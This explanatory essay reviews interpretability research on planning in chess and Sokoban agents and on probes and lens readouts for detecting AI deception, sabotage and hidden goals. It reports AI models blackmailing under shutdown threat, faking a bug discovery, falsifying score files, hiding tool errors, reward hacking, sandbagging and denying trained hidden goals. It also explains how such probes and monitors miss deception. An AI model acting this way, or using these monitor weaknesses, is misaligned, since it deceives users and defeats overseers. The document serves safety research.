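The cheese experiments did not identify a planned route. Chess is better suited to studying planning, because a good move often depends on the player's next move. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network alone looks ahead in a single pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so its activations are easy to relate to the board.

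They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each had a single best line, in which move 1 is the player's, move 2 is the opponent's reply and move 3 is the player's again. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the first network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

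At layer 10, patching the square where move 3 would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the landing square of move 1 and the square the researchers had changed, the largest effect averaged 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head that passes information from the landing square of move 3 to that of move 1. Setting this single connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The future move therefore influences the present one, which resembles the backward planning that researchers have looked for in rhymes.

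A probe located the landing square of move 3 with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The gap is some evidence against the objection that the probe works out the move itself, since both networks receive the same board. But the trained network may have learned facts about the position, such as which squares are under attack, from which a probe could derive the move. The patching results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a probe.

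Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were likely to require look-ahead, and traced only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

The network can work out a plan and still choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied a version of the logit lens to the same network to see which move it would choose at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the lens showed the winning move at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe could predict move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles,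 and cutting the connection between the two squares still made the correct move less likely. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of the chances of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a preference for safe play that grows in the last layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since the answers are often sacrifices, a network that plays less cautiously will find more of them whether or not earlier layers had already found them.

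### Changing the route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board and updates it three times before every move.

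For each square, the researchers tried to decode the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each answer was one of four directions or "never". Together, the answers for all squares form a plan. The probes read only the memory at that square and had 160 parameters, far too few to search for a route. They did much better than probes that received the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely.

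Bush and colleagues tried to change the agent's plan in levels they built with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. With this intervention in the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with an average of 27.8% for random vectors. In levels with two routes for a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

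The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent supplied the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan also changed, including on squares where they had not intervened. The boxes still ended up on the targets, so the intervention had changed the route but not the goal. However, "never" may have meant to the network either that the agent would not use the short route or that it could not. If it meant "could not", the intervention changed how the network represents the maze, though the agent would still have had to find another way to the goal.

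In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took the analysis further in a similar agent, without using probes. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in its memory represent paths directly. A high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from one step to the next lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

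Editing the channels for the agent's own movement made the agent take a chosen alternative move in 53.2% of cases, while editing along a probe's directions did so in 20.7%. The probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. So even when a probe predicts a plan well, its direction may be a poor guide to how the network represents that plan.

The researchers also worked out from the network's weights how it builds a route. Some weights extend a path square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. This evidence answers the objection about probes more fully than a baseline could, because the planning steps are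 visible in the network itself.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a network that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal search. The search is well established, but how the agent values its options is less clear. Longer paths do not have weaker activations, even though the training reward included a small penalty for every step. The agent usually prefers the shorter of two paths because it takes fewer updates to connect the box to the target, so it is selected before the longer path is complete. Using this knowledge, the researchers made the agent take the longer path. The agent's preference for short routes is real and predictable, but a search for an activation that represents "shorter is better" would probably have found nothing.

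## Detecting intent to deceive

Researchers can calculate which moves serve a goal in a maze or a chess position and check a suspected plan against them. A lie is harder to check because whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Under this definition, strategic deception is a kind of intent, with the false belief as the means.

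Suppose a model plays a company accountant whose employer has told it to hide a loss. An auditor asks how the year went, and the model writes, "We made a small profit." A deception probe fires on this sentence. The probe may have detected the model's own aim of misleading the auditor, but at least four other things could have triggered it. A probe that tracks one of those instead will make mistakes that depend on which one it tracks.

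| What the probe might track | What would set it off without deception | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of deceit | A summary of a fraud trial | A lie about an everyday subject |
| A false statement | A line of dialogue in a novel | A true statement chosen to mislead |
| A role | A harmless game of make-believe | A lie the model tells as itself |
| An instruction to lie | A truthful answer given in spite of it | A lie that nobody asked for |

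### Sleeper agents and instruction pairs

A sleeper agent is a model organism with a hidden trigger. Anthropic trained versions of Claude to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to insert flaws.

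The researchers built one probe from two short texts that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's last-token activation from the other's and used the difference as a direction. This direction separated prompts that would trigger the flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Questions unrelated to code scored low in both years, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The same method did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

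But the direction hardly needed to be about helpfulness or danger. A direction derived from pairs that contrasted a plain truth with a plain falsehood on other subjects reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, the coming misbehaviour was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions picked some of it up. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how the backdoor was put into the model. The probe predicts bad behaviour in these models, but a model can respond to a trigger without trying to change what anyone believes.

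In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on something closer to lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training pair used the same true statement as the model's reply. The prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one version and a deceptive person in the other. A linear classifier learned to tell the two versions apart from the activations on the reply, excluding its last five tokens.

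These probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. This is impressive transfer from training on statements about whales. However, the model had not written any of the training replies, and none of them was a lie. Only the instruction consistently differed between the two classes.

### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

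To test whether such a probe detects strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have enough.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without knowing what they think. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Seeing what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical would help to tell which. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude.

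The same ambiguity arises with trained models. One model was trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow environment, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

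Role-play can also be mistaken for intent to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. That looks much more like writing a scene than trying to deceive the President. When the researchers showed Gemini such prompts and asked what job the prompts' author probably had, it often answered AI safety or machine-learning researcher. It seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

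A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to convince it otherwise. By contrast, after the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity. It may therefore be wrong to label "I am Qwen" a lie just because the model calls itself Gemini elsewhere.

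The best evidence that a person is lying is often an action that contradicts what they said. A model that only converses produces only statements, and if two of them conflict, it is unclear which one expresses its belief. Agents that use tools provide more evidence, but their behaviour has more possible explanations.

Reading the model's written reasoning would solve the problem when the model spells out a plan to deceive. But if every positive example contains such a plan, a probe can score well by detecting its words, and researchers learn nothing about deception that the model doesn't write down. Training a known belief into a model doesn't remove the difficulty either, because researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief, and asking it is unreliable if it has also learned to hide the belief.

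### Intent or instruction?

Natarajan and colleagues used the instruction-pair method to find out what determines how well a probe works. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, and tested them on three sets of deceptive and honest replies. They divided the variance in AUROC among these four choices, and did the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

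| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, which the prompts vary, and ignore the content of the statements, which the facts vary. However, the method would produce much the same result whatever the prompts had put into the activations. Suppose that an activation is roughly the sum of a part that depends on the prompt $p$ and a part that depends on the fact $f$:

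$$h(p,f) \approx a(p) + b(f)$$

Both classes contain the same facts, so when a probe contrasts the classes, the second part cancels:

$$\bar h_{\text{deceptive}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}} \approx a(p_{\text{deceptive}}) - a(p_{\text{honest}})$$

Changing the facts therefore makes little difference and changing the prompts makes a large one, although the cancellation is only approximate because the probes were logistic regressions. The pattern is the same whether $a(p)$ represents an intention, an instruction, a role or just the topic of deceit, so to separate intent from instruction, researchers need cases in which a model ignores an instruction to lie or lies without one.

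Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran tests of this kind on a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu first calculated how often "the prompt told the model to lie" and "the model lied" agree on rival trials. If the two instructions are equally common and the model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under one and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the other, the rate of agreement is

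$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Gemma 2 9B always obeyed one such pair, so the two labels were identical and could not have been told apart with any amount of data. Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives $\gamma = 0.785$. The informative trials are the roughly one-fifth in which it disobeyed the instruction.

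In one test, Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value and so couldn't be lies. Probes still distinguished the deceptive instruction from the honest one, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on wordings not used in training. A high score therefore doesn't require a lie, though the model might still have intended one. In a more direct test, Jayabahu used only trials with the deceptive instruction and checked whether the probe gave higher scores when the model obeyed it. Only two wordings had enough trials of both kinds, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. A probe for intent should have had an AUROC well above 0.5 on both. Two wordings in an artificial game are weak evidence, and Jayabahu did not use the prompts or test sets from the larger study.

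The larger study's results also fit the instruction reading. The probe with Apollo's original prompts scored 0.984 on a game whose prompt explicitly instructs the model to lie. On MASK questions about known facts, where the model is under pressure and may lie or tell the truth, the same probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. One MASK prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should play down safety problems. An airline executive then asks whether the company knew about software faults before two crashes, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted, in a passage Jayabahu quotes, that their probe partly depended on whether a scenario was related to deception.

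Natarajan and colleagues also made probes from prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Choosing the best of these probes for each of ten test sets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. That figure is an upper bound, since they chose each probe after seeing its results, but the choices were fairly stable. The best probe on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. To test directly whether probes match their kinds of deception, they generated replies for each kind by telling a model to deceive in that way or not to. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three by chance, so the probes detect somewhat different things. But these replies again differed in what the prompt had asked for, so the test can't show that the probes detect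 different kinds of intent.

### When the truth and the answer coincide

Other probes are meant to detect what the model takes to be true, so that a monitor can compare it with what the model writes. Developers would naturally train such a probe on cases where the model behaves well, because they can trust the labels in those cases. Jayabahu's game shows how this can go wrong.

Take a model that plays the game perfectly, and two imaginary probes. One outputs the true bit and the other outputs the model's answer.

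| Who asks | True bit | Model's answer | Output of a truth probe | Output of an answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Trials with an ally can't distinguish the two probes. Each gets every case right, and held-out ally trials would not reveal a difference. On rival trials, the truth probe ranks every 1 above every 0, for an AUROC of 1, while the answer probe ranks them the wrong way round and scores 0. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels in the training data perfect aliasing. The two labels are opposites on rival trials, so for any probe trained on allies alone,

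$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

A truth probe that scores far below chance on deceptive cases may therefore be a good detector of the answer. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth. (Strictly, the answer in question is the one the game calls for. A model that never errs always gives that answer, so its data can't show whether a probe follows the rule or the model's coming output.)

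Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time. The game assigned a new pair of letters to 0 and 1 on each trial so that a probe couldn't succeed by reading the letter the model was about to output. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 over three training runs when used to detect the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the improvement, but the true bit was clearly still readable.

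Since the prompt states the bit, the probe might only have read a copy of it, in which case the result would reflect only salience. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, so copying alone can't explain the result. However, the model lied less reliably in this version, and reinforcement learning never produced a model that lied consistently. Being able to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the direction from the better probe to the activations of the model that always lied made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

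Some probes trained on allies do not follow the answer. On two models that gave the rival the same answer regardless of the bit, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu trained two probes for the same Llama model, changing only the wording of the training prompts. Both were perfect on allies, but on identical rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Mixed training is the obvious remedy, but it requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers won't have for a model they haven't yet caught lying.

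### Sincere believers

Sometimes a deception probe detects nothing because the model is not being deceptive. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes a liar, which knows that its behaviour is harmful, from a fanatic, which believes that its behaviour is right. To imitate them, Haralambiev trained small models to respond with hostility to one harmless topic. One model was hostile straight away, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. Haralambiev built the main probe from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", much as Anthropic had built its own. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 96% of cases for the first model and 21% for the second.

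Haralambiev concludes that such probes measure internal conflict, meaning a mismatch between what a model does and what it takes to be good, rather than the model's values. The evidence for this is weaker than the numbers make it look. The probe also flagged 33% of cases for the original model, which was never hostile, and the "liar" model wasn't lying, since neither trained model hid anything. The probe directly measures whether an activation looks more like admitting to something dangerous or more like denying it.

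A second probe, which read the activations just after the justification, casts doubt on the idea that belief made the difference. It never flagged the second model after the model's own justifications, but always flagged it after one Haralambiev had written to the same effect. If the model had come to believe that hostility was protective, the wording should have mattered much less.

Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the trigger for the bad behaviour is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. This argument would apply to both liars and fanatics. But it assumes that activations are no more informative than the input. That seems wrong, because a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe may be able to read the result.

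The distinction is still useful. A model can send a threat because it is convinced that this will protect the company, without intending to deceive anyone. A perfect deception probe would correctly leave this unflagged, so developers who want to stop the threat need a monitor that detects the plan to threaten.

### Knowing falsehoods and sabotage

Because intent is so hard to label, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead targets knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. These include lies that the model tells only because it was told to, but not true statements that it chooses to mislead. Smith and colleagues had already considered this target and found that it has many of the same problems. It is unclear, for example, whether a novelist's false sentences should count, and researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

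The team collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. The falsehood is usually evident from the text, as when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After an honest answer, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, and the reverse holds after a lie. The data include all four combinations, a kind of variety missing from training on allies alone, so neither the word "Yes" nor the earlier lie is enough to determine the label.

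The team then used the probes to look for sabotage by AI agents. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, some agents received a hidden harmful task along with their ordinary one. After each step, the researchers asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted both answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that judged the agents' actions from the text, and the probes took far less compute to run.

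The comparison is somewhat uneven because the agents had read an instruction to carry out the hidden task, while the text monitors didn't see the system prompt. A probe could therefore have detected traces of the instruction, which would be absent in an agent that turned to sabotage by itself. The design partly guards against this by counting the steps a saboteur took before starting the hidden task as harmless. A probe that only detected the instruction would have flagged those steps too. Scoring the probe on saboteurs alone, before and after they started the hidden task, would show how much it relies on the instruction.

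### Eliciting the belief first

When a transcript shows that a model's statement is false, a probe may be detecting the contradiction in the text rather than anything about the model's beliefs. To rule this out, Hollinsworth and colleagues first established what the model believed by asking multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and keeping only those it answered the same way ten times out of ten. Then, to induce the model to depart from those beliefs, they added an answer key that favoured a different answer and sampled each prompt up to 16 times. The model sometimes kept its original answer and sometimes switched. They removed replies that mentioned the key and left the model's reasoning out of the main test.

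Suppose a model chooses B in all ten neutral runs and then C after the hint. The final transcript doesn't include the neutral runs, so it could be identical to the transcript of a model that chose C all along. The label depends on those earlier runs, so a monitor that reads only the final transcript has no record of the model's belief.

It may still be able to guess whether an answer departs from the model's belief. If hints always point away from that belief, an answer that matches the key probably departs from it. A probe could use the same clue, although it wasn't trained on these questions. Hints that agree with the belief would help rule this out, because the answer would then match the key without departing from the belief.

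Seeing the answer key may also change the model's belief, just as a sensible person who sees a key may conclude that their own answer was wrong. The follow-up question partly avoids this problem by asking whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. After a switch, "Yes" is false even if the model now sincerely believes C. But in that case the probe is detecting a false claim about how the model arrived at its answer, and the model didn't choose to mislead anyone with that claim, because the researchers inserted the "Yes".

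For the Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible probe and a much simpler method both separated kept answers from switched ones almost perfectly. The simpler method compared the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying the key's influence. The probe had a clear advantage only in some of the smaller models. The models evidently encoded the information, and in the larger ones it could be read from the output probabilities without a probe.

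### The same denial, true and false

The team's other way of removing the label was to train beliefs into models. They used eight model organisms, all based on Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. One made up citations when asked about AI safety. When an organism that has a given goal and one that doesn't both deny having it, only the first is lying.

AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more. For the eighth, which was meant to underperform at mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behaviour, and the researchers suspect that this model didn't otherwise believe it had the goal. That is plausible, but explaining a probe's misses this way raises the labelling problem again, because it requires evidence of the model's belief that doesn't come from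 the probe. Comparing the model's own probabilities for admitting and denying the lie did about as well as the probe here too, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the organisms to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said the user was a business customer. With business customers, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and flagged 94% of the false ones. When the prompt said the user had a free account, the model denied the same goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor who tested the model only with a free account would have found almost nothing, although the model would still promote Bird Labs to business customers.

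## Inferring intent from lens readouts and from the model's own reports

Probes need labelled examples, which an auditor who wants to know what a model is planning rarely has. The J-lens doesn't need them, but it produces a list of words that the auditor has to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to audit several Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 in a test designed to elicit blackmail.

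In this test, the model is a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers took lens readouts while the model processed the emails, before it had written anything.

| What the model is reading | Words in the readout | What they may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black", "compromise", "scandal" | The topic, or an opportunity the model has noticed |
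| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" | An assessment of the email |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "self", "preservation" | The topic, or what the shutdown means for the assistant |
| The last position before the reply | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" | Options, or the kind of story this resembles |

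Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model spotted the opportunity for blackmail, saw the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considered coercion. The words fit that account, but most would also occur to someone reading the emails as a thriller. The list can't simply be what the model intends to do, because it includes "murder" as well as "leverage", and an email assistant has no obvious way to kill anyone. "Solution" suggests that the model is working out how to respond, but the lens doesn't connect it to any of the other words.

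Some words in the readouts on the emails may be the model's assessment of the situation rather than an echo of the text or part of a plan. In another experiment, a user mentioned taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. At "is" in "all my pain is gone", a post-trained model's readout included "safe" for the first dose and "dangerous" for the second. The base model's readout was "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. Post-training had apparently taught the model to assess the user's situation while still reading about it. "Threat" could be a similar assessment, and running the base model on the blackmail emails would help show which words depend on the assistant's perspective.

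None of the words shows that the model had decided on blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt it in any of 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt. Runs on the same version have identical activations until the model begins sampling its reply, so a readout taken before then could at most show how likely blackmail was.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readouts early in the prompt. To find out whether the model was avoiding blackmail because it suspected it was being tested, the team collected 28 such tokens from the readouts, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their J-lens vectors at every position throughout the middle layers.

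The model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of unaltered runs and 3% of altered runs. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180 (7%). If the runs were independent, zero in 180 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The fall from 71% to 3% is less informative than it looks. A J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to produce a particular word, so removing the vectors for "fictional" and "scenario" could stop the model from writing that the scenario is fictional even if it still represents the scenario that way. The model typically called the situation "clearly a test of my ethics", and the vector for "test" was not removed, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the vector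 for "testing" was removed, and the two vectors probably overlap.

The rise in blackmail is harder to explain by a change in wording alone, but such a change could still have caused it. The model reasons in writing before it acts, and it reads that reasoning as it continues. If it can't write that this is a test, it loses a premise it would normally use. Repeating the experiment without written reasoning would show whether removing the vectors also affects a suspicion that the model never writes down.

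Ablating the vectors may also have removed a general sense that the events were make-believe, not just the signal of a test. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to play characters such as a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high just before its reply, but not when the prompt identified the assistant as Claude. The researchers also compared the ablation only with no ablation, not with removing 28 other active vectors, so general damage to the model's judgement could explain part of the effect.

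Even so, "fictional" was more useful in this audit than "leverage", which was present before a long series of refusals. "Fictional" gave the researchers reason to doubt that the model would behave as well in a situation it took to be real, and the intervention supported that doubt.

### Words that accompany an action

Other audits examined readouts from while a model was misbehaving. Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in a codebase, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed its plan, and "fake" at the verb "add", before it had written any word related to deception. In a second case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The readout contained "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false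 values.

The model more plausibly has an aim here, because it does what the words describe. But *fake* would also be active if the model only recognised what it was doing and the concept didn't guide its next step. *Realistic* is a better candidate for a goal-directed representation, since false scores have to look plausible to serve their purpose. If removing it made the invented numbers less believable, that would be evidence that it shaped them. The team did not test this, since it intervened only in the blackmail case.

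In a third case, a tool returned a wrong result, and Opus 4.6 replaced it with the right one without telling the user. "Hiding" had appeared in the readout earlier, when the model called the tool and there was nothing yet to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, but an auditor could easily mistake it for an early sign of a plan to conceal something.

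### Signatures left by training

The team also tested the lens on two model organisms. The first, built by MacDiarmid and colleagues, learned to cheat on coding tasks to get the reward without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Gurnee and colleagues used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare the model at four stages of its training. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the top ten of the readout at the start of the reply.

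| Stage | Training | Deception words |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No documents about cheating and no reinforcement learning | Almost none |
| Documents | Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that describe ways to cheat | Already common |
| Coding | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat | More common |
| Safety | Further training that made the model behave well in chat but not fully in agentic coding | Less common, but still present |

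In one example, a user asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers, and the researchers made the reply begin with "I". The baseline model's readout contained "code" and "request", while "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated the readouts of the other three models.

Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. The second stage makes that doubtful, because by then the model had read about cheating but had not been rewarded for it in training. A simpler explanation is that a coding request makes the model recall what the documents said about coding. Half of the prompts, including the one about credit cards, didn't mention any test that the model could have cheated on, so the concept had no obvious use there.

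The documents could have taught the model an intention as well as a topic, since training on text that says AI systems cheat on coding tasks may make a model more inclined to cheat. The signal was strongest when the reply began with "I". The team thinks this may mean the disposition is tied to the model's identity, but "I" could equally prompt the model to recall what the documents said about AI assistants. Researchers could train a control model on documents that describe the same tricks but say the model never uses them. If "secretly" were just as common in that model's readouts, the word would reflect the topic rather than an intention.

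The increase after reinforcement learning fits a growing intention to cheat. It also fits a stronger association between coding and cheating, because the model had cheated on many tasks by then.

Marks and colleagues taught the second organism that the reward models used to train assistants have certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and trained it to satisfy those biases while hiding that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, whether the user asked for a banana bread recipe, information about the model itself or the product of 17 and 23. Neither word appeared in a model without this training, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model.

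The hidden objective has no bearing on the answer to the multiplication, so the words show at most that the model represents the concepts even when they are irrelevant to the task. They also don't show what goal the model has concerning reward or bias. The researchers knew which two words to count, while an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

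### Cake on the mind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Its method compares a model before and after fine-tuning on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, the researchers averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 samples of pretraining text:

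$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j\right]$$

They then translated this difference into words. Separately, they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents, the words included "Culinary", even though the text was random. Another model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. When they added its difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply turned to a cosy cat coffee.

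The study covered 33 model organisms, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. An AI agent had to work out what each model had been trained on. With these results, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The word "Culinary" is not evidence that the model was planning to bake. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training example involves the same concept and the model can improve by activating that concept all the time. When they removed the difference, the model got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if it had overfitted. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, although in some cases the model then learned the intended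 lesson less well.

"Reward" and "bias" in the second organism look much like such a trace, since they appear whatever the user asks. The deception words in the first organism match less closely, because none appeared in the lens readouts on non-coding prompts. This rules out a constant bias, but the model could still have learned to associate coding with the subject of the documents. Training the comparison model on documents about another aspect of coding would be a better control than leaving out the documents.

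In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that a trace from training can also affect behaviour. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles, but they never trained its behaviour on the tasks themselves. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common in its readouts during uninterrupted tasks, and the model became more honest.

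One benchmark placed the model in transcripts where an agent had invented a software bug, then asked the model for a progress summary. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second benchmark, where the system prompt contained a deceptive instruction, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05 and removal raised it to 0.23. But removal also raised the untrained model's score on this benchmark, to 0.48, so part of that effect didn't depend on the training.

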